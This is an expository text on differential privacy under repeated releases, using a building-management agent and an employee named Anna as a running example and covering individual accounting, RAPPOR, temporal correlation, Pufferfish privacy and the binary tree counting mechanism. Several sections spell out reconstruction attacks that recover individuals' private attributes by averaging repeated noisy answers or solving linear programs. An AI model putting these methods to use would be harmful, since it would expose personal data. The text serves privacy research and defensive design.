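All these calculations assume that somebody's record could affect every answer, but most records don't. If the agent asks how many people on the twelfth floor cycle to work, and Anna works on the third, the answer has the same distribution with or without her record. Individual accounting keeps a separate total of privacy loss for each person and adds to it only when a query can depend on that person's record. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) does this with one privacy filter per record. It measures loss by Rényi differential privacy, the family of definitions that zCDP comes from, and the parameters again add up.

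Suppose Anna fits the description in 40 of the year's 365 questions, and her colleague Ben in 200. At ε = 0.1 per question and δ = 10⁻⁶, Anna's total privacy loss is about 3.5 and Ben's is 8.4. Ordinary accounting gives both of them 11.9. The owners could cap everyone at 100 relevant questions, for a total of about 5.8. The mechanism would then leave Ben out of every count after his hundredth relevant question, while Anna would stay in for the whole year.

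Tracking a separate privacy budget for each person saves budget but has two drawbacks. First, the counts drift downwards as people reach their caps and are left out, starting with those who match many queries. Second, each person's remaining budget has to stay secret, because it depends on their record. If the agent could see that a query about wheelchair users had changed Anna's remaining budget, that would reveal that she uses a wheelchair.

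### After the last permitted answer

When the budget runs out, the mechanism can stop answering queries. In the protocol of Rogers and colleagues, it returns a blank for every query after that point. Stopping reveals nothing new about the register, since it depends only on ε values that the agent chose. But an agent that runs a building may have to keep operating without new information.

It can also repeat an old answer. This is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee still holds, but the answer becomes less accurate as the real number changes. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, save budget from the start with a mechanism that recomputes a statistic at regular intervals and repeats the result in between. If each arrival can change the statistic by at most 1, repeating an answer for s arrivals adds an error of up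 to s. A stream of T arrivals then needs only T/s fresh answers, each with noise of about √(T/s)/ε. The two errors balance at s = (T/ε²)^(1/3), leaving out logarithmic factors. For 35,000 arrivals and ε = 1, that means one fresh answer for every 33 arrivals.

A fixed default, such as "assume that fifty people need help on the stairs", protects privacy completely because it doesn't use the register. But it can be wrong by any amount, so it makes sense only when the owners know which kind of mistake is safe.

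Like the publication times of the headcounts, the timing of either substitute must not depend on the raw data.

Of these choices, only granting more budget gives up the original guarantee. The agent still has the old answers in memory, so the privacy loss from new answers adds to the earlier loss. If the owners allow ε = 1 each year and Anna's record stays in the register for ten years, her total ε is 10 under basic composition, or about 3.3 under zCDP if the whole budget was set with that rule and δ = 10⁻⁶.

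### Rebuilding the register

Owners who need the information might ignore the exhausted budget and continue with the same noise. Suppose they do, and the agent asks a question every 15 minutes. Each time, it makes a new list of names by tossing a coin for each person in the register, then asks how many people on the list cycle to work.

Anna is on about half of the lists. If she cycles, the counts for lists with her name are higher by 1 on average than the counts for lists without it. If she doesn't, the two averages differ only by chance. So the agent subtracts the average for lists without her name from the average for lists with it, and guesses that she cycles if the difference is more than one half.

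At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 14 and the random choice of other names contributes up to 16, for a combined standard deviation of about 21. After a year and 35,040 answers, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the guess about Anna is right about 98.6% of the time. The agent can use the same answers to guess about everyone else, and should be right about roughly 986 of the thousand people. At one question a day, its guesses would be right 59% of the time after a year and 76% after ten.

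More elaborate noise would not solve the problem. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), three years before the definition of differential privacy appeared. They considered a database with one secret bit per person and an observer who can ask for the total over any group. If every answer is within E of the truth, the observer can search for a set of bits that matches every answer to within E, and any such set will be wrong about at most 4E people.

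Some people may cycle according to the real register but not according to the one the observer found. They form a group, so the observer has an answer for them. The group's real total is its size, and its total in the observer's register is 0. Both totals are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people cycle according to the observer's register but not the real one. The observer is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. If the answers are accurate to within 10, the observer is right about at least 960 of the thousand people.

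That attack needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many to ask for. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that uses about n(log₂ n)² random groups and works when the errors are much smaller than √n. It uses linear programming to find a value between 0 and 1 for each person that fits all the answers, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. For 1,000 people, that is about 100,000 questions, which the agent would reach in under three years. To answer that many questions within a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the mechanism would need to add normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1,700, which is more than the number of people in the register.

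## Secrets that stay the same from one reading to the next

The agent rebuilt the tower's register by asking thousands of different questions. Repeating one question is enough to reveal a person's answer if the true answer never changes and every reply has fresh noise. Suppose the tower has no register, and each employee's phone sends the agent a daily reply on whether its owner needs help on the stairs in a fire. The phone uses randomised response at ε = 0.1, so it sends the true answer with probability 0.525 and the false one otherwise. Anna has a permanent knee injury, so her true answer is always yes.

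Each yes multiplies the agent's odds that she needs help by e^0.1, and each no divides them by the same factor. In log-odds, that means adding or subtracting 0.1. True answers are slightly more common than false ones, so the expected daily gain in favour of the truth is

0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005.

| Fresh answers | Worst-case bound on the log-odds | Expected log-odds for the truth | The same as odds | Chance that the majority is right |
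|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.005 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 to 1 | 61% |
| 365 | 36.5 | 1.8 | 6 to 1 | 83% |
| 3,650 | 365 | 18 | 80 million to 1 | 99.9% |

The worst-case bound is very loose, as it was for the daily questions about the register, because it allows for every answer pointing the same way. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) audits these protocols by running attacks on τ repeated collections and comparing the measured privacy loss with the bound of τε.

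The leak is still real, because the expected gain eventually exceeds the random spread around it. After one year, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.9, about as large as the gain, and the majority of Anna's answers could easily be false. After ten years, it is 6, against a gain of 18, and the majority is wrong for only one person in 800. An agent that began with a 0.1% suspicion about Anna would typically reach 0.6% after the first year and near certainty after the tenth. It could do this without sophisticated reasoning or even storing the answers, because a running tally of yeses minus noes contains everything they reveal about her.

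At larger values of ε, an observer can learn an unchanging secret in days instead of years. In *RAPPOR*, Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) consider the coin-flip survey with ε = ln 3 and a respondent who says yes 75 times out of 100. Each of the 50 surplus yeses multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 3, so for an observer who started from even odds, the probability that the true answer is no falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴.

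Counts with normally distributed noise also leak at a predictable rate. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) measures the precision of one release by dividing the square of one person's largest possible contribution by the variance of the noise, which equals ε²/(2 ln(1.25/δ)). At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1/2,800. If the agent knows everyone else's data and Anna's contribution stays the same, it therefore needs about 2,800 independent releases before the typical error of their average is as small as her contribution. With a release every 15 minutes, this takes 29 days.

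### Drawing the noise once

Anna's phone can prevent this by drawing its noisy answer once, storing it and sending the same answer every day. The later answers are copies of the first, so they are post-processing, and the agent's odds never change by more than a factor of e^0.1, however many years it collects answers.

Reusing the answer keeps the total from becoming more accurate over time. For a thousand employees, averaging a year of fresh answers would lower the standard deviation of the corrected total from 316 people to 17, whereas with stored answers it stays at 316. But as long as the agent can tell whose answer is whose, averaging fresh answers would also expose Anna.

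A stored answer can also identify the person who sends it if it is much longer than one bit, because the same distinctive string of bits appears in every report. RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser, adds a second layer of noise to prevent this. In one use, Google collected people's home pages, because malicious software often changes them. The browser first converts the home page into a row of 128 bits, in which two hash functions each set one bit to 1. It then sets each bit to 1 with probability f/2, sets it to 0 with probability f/2, and otherwise leaves it alone. The browser stores this result, called the permanent randomised response, and never sends it. For each report it randomises the stored row again, sending a 1 with probability 0.75 where the stored bit is 1 and with probability 0.5 where it is 0.

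An observer with enough reports can average away the second layer and recover the stored row. The first layer remains, and for h hash functions it limits the loss from an unlimited number of reports to

ε_∞ = 2h ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)).

Chrome's home-page collection had h = 2 and f = 0.75. This gives ε_∞ = 2.04, compared with 0.53 for a single report, so reports about one unchanging home page can together multiply the odds by at most 7.7. Because of the added noise, RAPPOR could detect only common pages. With about 14 million respondents, a domain needed roughly 14,000 users to stand out. Erlingsson and colleagues found 31 unexpected domains.

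### When the value changes

The stored answer protects Anna only while her true answer stays the same. Suppose her knee heals in June. If the phone keeps sending the old answer, her privacy is safe but the information is out of date. If it draws a new answer for the new value, the two answers differ about half the time, and when they do, the agent learns the exact day her condition changed. No finite ε bounds this leak, because a phone whose value hasn't changed never switches its answer. RAPPOR's second layer makes the date harder to determine, but this protection weakens as reports accumulate before and after the change.

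A value can also keep changing while the secret behind it stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a person who reports her age in days. The software draws new permanent noise for each day's value, but every answer is evidence about the same birth date, so an observer can again average out the noise. They suggest ending the collection after a certain number of reports or increasing the noise exponentially. For values that change quickly and depend on one another, they recommend dividing ε_∞ over time.

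For facts that change every few years, the phone could draw a new answer on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Only the noisy answers themselves could then reveal anything about when Anna's knee healed. One draw per quarter at ε = 0.1 makes 40 draws in ten years, for a worst-case bound of 4. If the fact never changes, the expected log-odds are 0.2 instead of 18. The drawback is that the agent may act on information that is up to three months old as well as noisy.

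*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) describes RAPPOR's reuse of answers as a heuristic that blocks one obvious attack but doesn't stop the formal privacy loss from growing with the number of collections. It also criticises a similar method at Microsoft, whose guarantee depends on how other users behave and may not protect someone with unusual habits. The paper's own protocol, THRESH, collects new estimates only when the old total seems wrong.

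In this model, each phone receives a new private bit at every reading, such as whether its owner used the lift. People belong to subgroups, and everyone in a subgroup has the same probability of receiving a 1. The protocol divides time into periods of ℓ readings. In each period, a phone compares its own recent average with its average at the last update and casts a noisy vote on whether the published total is out of date. If enough phones vote for an update, all the phones send noisy estimates and the agent gets a new total.

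With simple voting, a small change could lead some phones to vote for an update in every period, using up the privacy budget without ever reaching the threshold. THRESH therefore lets phones with a large discrepancy vote in every period and phones with a small one vote in only a few. It also caps the number of votes and estimates from each phone that may depend on its data. Once a phone reaches its cap, it sends random messages unrelated to its data, which keeps the total privacy loss within ε for any input.

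The model's assumptions affect only accuracy, which depends on how often the population changes. If everyone belongs to one subgroup of n people, estimating the share to within α requires, up to logarithmic factors, at least 1/α² readings per period and fewer than εα√n changes. With 14 million users, ε = 1 and α = 0.05, that allows about 190 changes, however many periods pass without one. A tower with a thousand employees is limited to three changes at ε = 1 and α = 0.1, and to none at ε = 0.1. Only shifts in a subgroup's shared probability count as changes. If only Anna's habits change, the total hardly moves, so the other phones are not prompted to update.

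### Habits that connect the readings

Anna comes and goes every day, but someone who is in the building at 10.15 is usually still there at 10.30. Event-level privacy at ε = 0.1 limits how much one reading can affect the distribution of outputs when all the other readings stay fixed. But an observer who knows her habits can use the other readings as evidence about that one.

Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations*, calculate how much this adds. Their observer knows everyone else's data and the probabilities with which Anna moves from one state to another. Let α_t be the most that the outputs up to time t can change the log-odds about her state at t. Then

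α_t = ln[(q(e^α_{t−1} − 1) + 1) / (d(e^α_{t−1} − 1) + 1)] + ε.

With two states, q is the probability that she was in the building a quarter of an hour earlier if she is in now, and d is the same probability if she is out now. If q and d are equal, her present state gives no information about the previous one, so the logarithm is zero and only ε remains. If q = 1 and d = 0, her state never changes and all the earlier loss carries over. Later outputs add to the loss in the same way, calculated backwards from the end of the stream. The total loss for one reading is the backward loss plus the forward loss, minus ε, because both include the ε for that reading.

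The table shows how this applies to the headcount at ε = 0.1, assuming Anna is equally likely to stay put whether she is in or out.

| Chance that her state is the same at the next reading | Limit of the loss for one reading | An even guess can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 97% | 2.5 | 93% |
| 100% | none, grows as 0.1 × T | certainty |

The third row is closest to an office worker, since a 3% chance of leaving at each reading gives an average stay of a little over eight hours. The loss levels off at 2.5 because last week's readings are almost no help in inferring whether she is in now. To bring the loss back down to 0.1, the owners would have to protect each reading at about ε = 0.0031, which gives an average error of more than 300 people. They would need nearly the same noise to protect an eight-hour visit of 32 readings as a group.

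The loss can also grow without limit for a fact that can change in only one direction. An example is a diagnosis that doctors never withdraw, where a healthy person stays healthy until the next day with probability q. A long series of outputs that point to good health is strong evidence that Anna was healthy at the start, because otherwise she would have been ill throughout. Each output can add up to ε to the log-odds, minus ln(1/q) for the chance that she became ill in the meantime. Cao and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit when ε is larger than ln(1/q). If one healthy person in a thousand receives the diagnosis each day, ln(1/q) is only about 0.001, so ε = 0.1 is far too large to keep the loss bounded.

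A smaller ε may mainly delay the privacy loss. In simulations with strong correlations between 50 possible locations, the loss rose noticeably for about 8 steps at ε = 1 and about 80 steps at ε = 0.1, but its final level was not much lower at ε = 0.1.

Event-level privacy still holds, since its guarantee does not cover a change in Anna's whole day. Cao and colleagues also prove that correlation does not increase the user-level bound of Tε, which already covers a change in all her readings.

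### Building the habits into the definition

Pufferfish privacy makes the observer's assumptions part of the guarantee. The designer specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that the observer must not be able to tell apart, and a class Θ of probability distributions for how the data might arise. For every such pair s and s′, every distribution θ in Θ under which both are possible, and every set S of outputs, the mechanism must satisfy

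Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s′, θ].

Here s could be "Anna was in at 10.15" and s′ "Anna was out at 10.15". The rest of her day follows θ rather than staying fixed, so if she was in at 10.15 she was probably also in at 10.30, and the noise has to hide the effects of her presence at both times.

*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) provides a general mechanism for any choice of secrets and distributions, and a faster one, the Markov Quilt Mechanism, for data whose dependencies form a network. For a time series, the faster mechanism picks two readings, one on each side of 10.15, far enough away to reveal very little about whether Anna was there at that time. It protects all the readings between them as a group and reserves part of ε for what the two boundary readings reveal. Once the observer knows the boundary readings, readings further away reveal nothing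 more about this.

Suppose the tower publishes a single number for the year, the sum of all its quarter-hour headcounts, and Anna's state persists with probability 97%. At ε = 0.1, the best boundaries are about 22 hours away on each side, and the average error is about 2,100, which hardly matters in a yearly sum of around eight million. Treating the readings as independent would reduce the error to 10 but give too little protection. Protecting all 35,040 readings as one group would raise it to 350,000. If a fact never changes, however, no reading is far enough away to serve as a boundary, so the mechanism has to protect the whole year as one group.

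The guarantee also depends on Θ. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* proves that little privacy is lost if the observer's beliefs lie just outside Θ, but the beliefs of an agent that has found a pattern the designer never considered may lie much further outside it. Pufferfish guarantees also don't always compose, which is a serious drawback when an observer collects outputs for years. Under certain conditions, the Markov Quilt Mechanism does compose, and its privacy parameter worsens gradually with repeated use.

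### Filters and trained models

An observer doesn't need to know Anna's habits in advance if it can learn them from data. The simplest tool is a filter, which combines each noisy reading with a prediction from earlier ones. *Error Bounds and Guidelines for Privacy Calibration in Differentially Private Kalman Filtering* (2019) treats filtering as a legitimate use of private data and notes that it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. The building agent would filter the headcounts just to do its job. Averaging 32 overnight readings, when nobody comes or goes, lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 14 people to 2.5.

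An attacker can use the same calculation. *Replacement AutoEncoder* (2017) describes earlier work in which filters removed most of the independent noise from time series when the noise had low variance, while high-variance noise made the data useless. One proposed defence gives the noise the same pattern over time as the data, which makes the two harder to separate.

Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, added noise to location traces and trained a neural network to recover the originals. The traces came from two public datasets, one of 10,357 taxis in Beijing over a week and one of 182 people who recorded their journeys over three years. The network could learn to correct differences between noisy and real traces, such as zigzags across the map where a real car would follow a road.

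One of the two mechanisms they attacked adds Laplace noise to the coordinates. The other, SDD, draws a random distance and direction for each step. Against SDD, the network's reconstructions of the taxi routes were on average at least 68% closer to the true routes than the noisy versions were, at every ε tested. When the attackers trained the network only on the other dataset, the improvement was about 61% for the taxi routes and 40% for the personal journeys. When the dataset, mechanism and ε used in training all differed from the target's, results ranged from no success to a 66% improvement.

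These percentages are hard to interpret as privacy losses because they compare the reconstruction with the noisy trace, not with what an attacker could have guessed about a Beijing taxi without any trace. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise moves points by on the order of 165 kilometres, so guessing the city centre would remove most of the error. This may explain why the improvement against Laplace noise was over 98% at ε = 0.1 and only about 30% at ε = 100, where the published trace reveals far more. The problem is smaller for SDD, which distorts the traces much less.

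Buchholz and colleagues state that their attack doesn't show a flaw in differential privacy itself. The network uses only published traces and other data the attacker already has, so its output is post-processing. But the guarantee covers one step rather than a whole route, because they calibrated the noise to 16.5 kilometres, the furthest a taxi can drive at 90 km/h in the 11 minutes between two location fixes. If each step has ε = 0.1, the bound for a 100-step route is ε = 10, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 22,000.

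Later work on location data has the same gap. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) studies the re-identification of 100,000 real users in Japan. It protects each location point separately, using a method that makes nearby places hard to tell apart, and describes protecting complete trajectories as an open challenge. Its ε is a rate per metre, so it isn't comparable with the values here. *Learning to Attack* (2025) reviews several attacks that recover traces from differentially private releases and observes that they typically assume the location at each moment is protected separately, which ignores how each location depends on the previous one.

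The problem also affects data other than locations. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) examines an Apple mechanism that adds noise to each item a phone reports, and concludes that hiding single items is not enough when an attacker can combine many items from the same user. Here too, the guarantee for each item held, but it didn't cover what the attack inferred about the user.

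*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines traces from AI agents that learn by acting in simulated scenes. The attacker sees only the gradients, the numerical updates that each agent's learning produces, in order. From these, a trained model recovered the agents' actions almost perfectly and reconstructed what they had seen with a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range, taking less than 5 milliseconds per image. The defences that left substantial leakage were pruning, which drops some of the numbers in each update, and mild rounding. Neither comes with an ε, so the attack did not break a differential privacy guarantee.

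## Running counts with bounded total privacy loss

Anna's phone protected a permanent fact by drawing its noise once and reusing it. The same idea makes it possible to publish a running total for years. Suppose that every minute the tower publishes the number of entries since the system started. Anna's entry at 8.55 on Monday then affects every later total, but a mechanism can still protect any single entry under one fixed ε that covers the entire transcript of totals.

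Two simple methods bound the total privacy loss but add too much noise to the totals. The first adds fresh noise to every running total. An entry in the first minute changes all T totals, so each needs Laplace noise of scale T/ε. The second adds noise to each minute's count and sums the noisy counts. Each entry then affects only one noisy count, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough, but the total after t minutes contains t separate noise draws.

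The binary tree mechanism avoids both extremes by adding noise to subtotals over intervals of different lengths. Dwork and colleagues published it in 2010, and Chan, Shi and Song independently developed a similar method.

### Eight minutes and fifteen subtotals

For T = 8, the mechanism counts the entries in each minute, in each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, in the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and in the whole run 1–8. It adds Laplace noise once to each of these 15 subtotals and builds every running total from the noisy results. The binary digits of the minute number determine which subtotals it needs. Seven is 111 in binary, or 4 + 2 + 1, so the total after seven minutes is the sum of the noisy subtotals for minutes 1–4, minutes 5–6 and minute 7.

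| Minute | In binary | Subtotals added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 101 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 110 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 111 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1–8 |

Suppose Anna enters in minute 6. Her entry counts towards the four subtotals covering minutes 6, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. Every other minute also belongs to exactly four subtotals, one of each length. Removing one entry therefore changes the 15 subtotals by a total of 4, so adding Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to each is enough to keep the total privacy loss within ε.

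Any set of noisy subtotals that the mechanism could produce with Anna's entry in the data could also be produced without it. Removing her entry lowers four of the true subtotals by 1, so the noisy values stay the same if the noise draws for those four are each higher by 1 and the other eleven draws are unchanged. Shifting a Laplace draw of scale 4/ε by 1 changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(ε/4), so the four shifts change the joint density by a factor of at most e^ε. All 15 noisy subtotals together are therefore private at ε. The running totals are post-processing because they are sums of these subtotals.

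Subtotals 6 and 5–8 don't appear in the table, so only two of Anna's four subtotals affect the running totals. The mechanism still can't add less noise, because an entry in minute 1 affects four subtotals that do appear.

### Two years at one reading a minute

Two years of readings, one a minute, come to about T = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The subtotals now have 21 different lengths, from one minute to the whole run. Each entry touches 21 of them, so at ε = 1 each subtotal gets Laplace noise of scale 21. Minute numbers below 2²⁰ have at most 20 binary digits, so an answer adds at most 20 subtotals. Its standard deviation is at most

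√(20 × 2 × 21²) ≈ 133.

On average only half the digits are 1, so a more typical figure is 94. A thousand people who each badge in 500 times a year make a million entries in two years, so an error of 133 is about 0.01% of the final total. Adding fresh noise to every total would require a noise scale of about a million, as large as the final total. Adding noise to each minute's count would give a standard deviation of about 1,450 by the end.

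The next table gives the largest standard deviation during runs of different lengths at ε = 1.

| Length of run | T | Fresh noise on every total | Noise on every minute's count | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 2¹⁰ | 1,450 | 45 | 49 |
| 23 days | 2¹⁵ | 46,000 | 256 | 88 |
| 2 years | 2²⁰ | 1.5 million | 1,450 | 133 |
| 16 years | 2²³ | 12 million | 4,100 | 163 |

For runs of up to about a thousand steps, adding noise to every minute's count is slightly more accurate than the tree and much simpler. For longer runs the tree is more accurate, because its error grows only as a power of log T. Publishing one total an hour instead of one a minute helps surprisingly little, lowering the two-year figure from 133 to 79. T must be known at the start to choose the noise scale, so a stream with no planned end needs an extension of the method.

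These figures describe one reading at a time. If the agent raises an alarm whenever a reading crosses some threshold, the largest error in the whole run matters more. A bound from Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, puts its expected value at no more than

2 × 21 × (ln 2²¹ + 21 ln(4/3)) ≈ 865.

The standard deviation of one reading grows as (log T)^1.5/ε, and the expected largest error grows as (log T)²/ε. The 2010 analysis gave an exponent of 2.5 for the largest error, and later researchers lowered it to 2 without changing the algorithm.

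Dwork and colleagues' published version also protects the counter's memory against a single intrusion. It starts the count at a random value instead of zero, so the true count is never in memory. It also draws a noise value for each block of minutes when the block begins, adds it to every output during the block, and erases it when the block ends.

Suppose an intruder copies the memory after Anna's entry. Without her entry, the count in memory would be the same if the random starting value had been higher by 1. A higher starting value would also raise the outputs from before her entry, but lowering the noise by 1 on each of at most 20 finished blocks cancels this, and the mechanism has already erased those noise values. This again takes at most 21 shifts at scale 21, for a total of ε = 1. Every output now contains 21 noise draws, which gives a standard deviation of 136. Protection against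 one break-in therefore adds almost nothing to the worst-case noise.

### How small the error can be

Dwork and colleagues also stated that every private counter's error must grow at least as fast as log T. The argument for this bound uses a short burst of entries at an unknown time. For example, there could be about 105,000 possible streams, each two years long, with one entry per minute for ten consecutive minutes and no other entries. No two streams have overlapping bursts.

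If every output is less than 5 away from the true count, an observer can tell which stream it is, because the true count is 10 at the end of that stream's burst but still 0 in any stream with a later burst. Suppose a mechanism with ε = 1 were this accurate in at least half of its runs on every stream. Each stream differs from an empty one by ten entries, so by group privacy, outputs that identify a given burst must have a probability of at least ½ · e^−10 on the empty stream. Over all possible bursts, these probabilities would add up to about 2.4, which is impossible. Therefore, on at least one of the streams, more than half of the runs must contain an error of 5 or more.

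Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2025), in *Count on Your Elders*, proved a bound of the same order for streams of random coin tosses, which showed that such sparse streams are not unusually hard cases. Henzinger, Upadhyay and Upadhyay (2022), in *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that the mean squared error of any private counter must grow at least as fast as (log T)². For the largest error under pure privacy, a gap remained between the log T lower bound and the tree's (log T)² error.

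In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) closed the gap sixteen years after the first bound. They proved that the expected largest error must grow at least as fast as (log T)²/ε under pure privacy. Under approximate privacy with a fixed ε and a small fixed δ, it must grow at least as fast as (log T)^1.5, a rate that a tree with normal noise achieves. Both bounds come from having to publish every running total, and they hold even for a mechanism that sees the entire stream in advance.

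The proof first shows that it is enough to consider noise that doesn't depend on the data. It then arranges the T outputs along the bottom of a binary tree and splits the noise in each output into contributions from the branching points above it. When two neighbouring stretches of the stream join, the gap between the highest and lowest noise in the combined stretch is at least the average of the two old gaps, plus an amount that depends on how unpredictable the contribution at the join is. These amounts add up over the about log₂ T joins between a single output and the whole stream.

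Privacy requires these unpredictable contributions to be large. Suppose they were small, and someone hid a group of D entries at an unknown time. An observer could search for the group down the tree from the top. At each branching point, the observer would look at the noise in parts of the stream that the group can't have affected, and use it to predict the contribution at that point. Subtracting the prediction would usually show which branch contains the group.

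The search follows the indicated direction with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, so it can still succeed after a misleading reading. Compared with blind guessing, it improves the chance of finding the group by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of levels. Under pure privacy, changing D entries can change a probability by a factor of at most e^(εD), up to a constant in the exponent. D must therefore be at least of order (log T)/ε, and so must the unpredictable noise at many of the joins. Summed over the levels, this gives (log T)²/ε. For approximate privacy, the observer combines measurements from all levels to estimate a single entry. This forces noise of order only √(log T) at each level, for a total of (log T)^1.5.

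Harrison and Leeman, working at the same time and building on an early version of this proof, covered every δ up to 1/4 and also settled the squared error. Their result makes approximate privacy much less appealing here, because when δ is at most 1/T, as is usually recommended, the largest error grows as (log T)², just as it does with δ = 0.

These results are about growth rates. The proof by Harrison and Leeman requires T · max(ε, δ) to be at least e^5500, a number with 2,389 digits, so it does not apply to a run of two years. At that length, a better method could still have a much smaller error than the basic tree. The growth rates also assume that events can be frequent. Bairaktari and colleagues cite earlier work on streams with at most n_e events, where the error needs to grow only as log T + (log n_e)². That would suit a fire door that opens a few dozen times in two years.

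### The general form of the method

Matrix factorisation describes the tree and both simple methods in the same terms. Let x be the column of T counts, one per minute, and A the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that Ax lists the running totals. Choose matrices L and R with A = LR, and publish

L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz,

where z is a column of independent noise draws. R determines which combinations of the counts get noise, and L assembles the answers from them. With Laplace noise, the largest expected squared error of any output is

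(2/ε²) × (largest sum of squares in a row of L) × (largest sum of absolute values in a column of R)².

The largest column sum of R is the sensitivity, and the largest row sum of L measures how much noise an answer collects. If R is A and L changes nothing, the column sum is T and the mechanism adds fresh noise to every total. If R changes nothing and L is A, the row sum is T and the mechanism adds noise to every minute's count. In the tree for eight minutes, R has 15 rows of zeros and ones, its largest column sum is 4, and the largest row sum of L is 3. According to *Streaming Private Continual Counting via Binning* (2024), most known counters whose errors average to zero fit this form.

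Better choices of L and R reduce the error by a constant factor. Splitting each block of the tree into 17 parts instead of two produces fewer levels, so each entry counts toward fewer subtotals, though an answer may need more subtotals from each level. Subtraction reduces the number needed. Andersson and colleagues give the example of nine readings in three groups of three. The total after eight readings takes four subtotals by addition (two groups and two single readings) but only two by subtraction (all nine minus the ninth), which halves the variance. The mechanism can compute this answer before the ninth reading arrives, because that reading cancels out and only the two noise values have to be drawn early.

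R can also contain fractions. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, used numerical optimisation to find a good small factorisation, then extended it to any length with a recursive construction. Their table compares methods by the constant c in the largest squared error, which is about c(log₂ T)³/ε². The right-hand column converts this leading term to a standard deviation for the two-year run.

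| Method, with Laplace noise | c | Standard deviation at T = 2²⁰, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 2 | 126 |
| 17-way tree | 0.47 | 61 |
| 17-way tree with subtraction | 0.23 | 43 |
| The same, averaging several ways to form each total | 0.12 | 31 |
| Optimised factorisation | 0.078 | 25 |

Smaller terms change these figures somewhat at finite lengths, which is why the binary tree has 126 here and 133 in the exact calculation. The best method still cuts the error to about a fifth, and it keeps only about log T numbers in memory. Arkhipov and Kalinin also prove that no factorisation containing only zeros and ones can bring c below 0.168. The last two methods in the table get below 0.168 because their matrices also contain other numbers. Bhowmik and Hasan (2026), in *Costs of Arbitrary Real Matrix Factorizations for Pure-DP Continual Counting*, show that with Laplace noise the squared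 error must grow at least on the order of (log T)³ for any choice of L and R. Harrison and Leeman extend this lower bound to every pure mechanism, whether or not it uses a factorisation.

### Laplace or normal noise

With normal noise, sensitivity is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an entry that touches 21 subtotals has a sensitivity of √21, or about 4.6, instead of 21. But the guarantee then needs a δ above 0. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the exact formula for normal noise requires a standard deviation of 4.22 times the sensitivity. For the two-year binary tree, the largest standard deviation of the noise in any running count is then 87, compared with 133 for Laplace noise.

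Normal noise also allows a different factorisation, in which L and R both equal the square root of A. The numbers in each column of that matrix shrink slowly, from 1 to 1/2 to 3/8 and so on. Over two years they add up to about 1,155, so with Laplace noise this factorisation would be much worse than the tree. Their squares add up to only a few units, so with normal noise the typical error over the two years is about 23 at δ = 10⁻⁶. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that under normal noise the best factorisation is the same for all values of ε and δ, so designers need to find it only once.

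Normal noise has to grow as δ shrinks, but Laplace noise does not depend on δ. For the two-year binary tree, the two are equally accurate at a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹². Andersson and colleagues compare the square-root factorisation with a 19-way tree that uses subtraction and Laplace noise. They find that the tree has the lower mean squared error for long streams once δ falls below the order of T^−0.92, which would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for two years. But their comparison uses a looser formula for normal noise, and they note that a tighter analysis could probably reduce its constant. With the exact formula, the crossover for a two-year run is below 10⁻⁹. Normal noise is therefore the better choice for owners who accept δ = 10⁻⁶, and Laplace noise for those who want no chance of failure.

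### What the agent can do with the totals

After two years with the Laplace tree at ε = 1, the agent still has all of its roughly one million totals. Together, they can multiply its odds about any one entry by at most e, or about 2.7. The same limit would apply to a sixteen-year run planned at ε = 1, but each subtotal would need more noise. At ε = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 1.1, and the largest standard deviation over two years is 1,330, only about 0.13% of a million entries.

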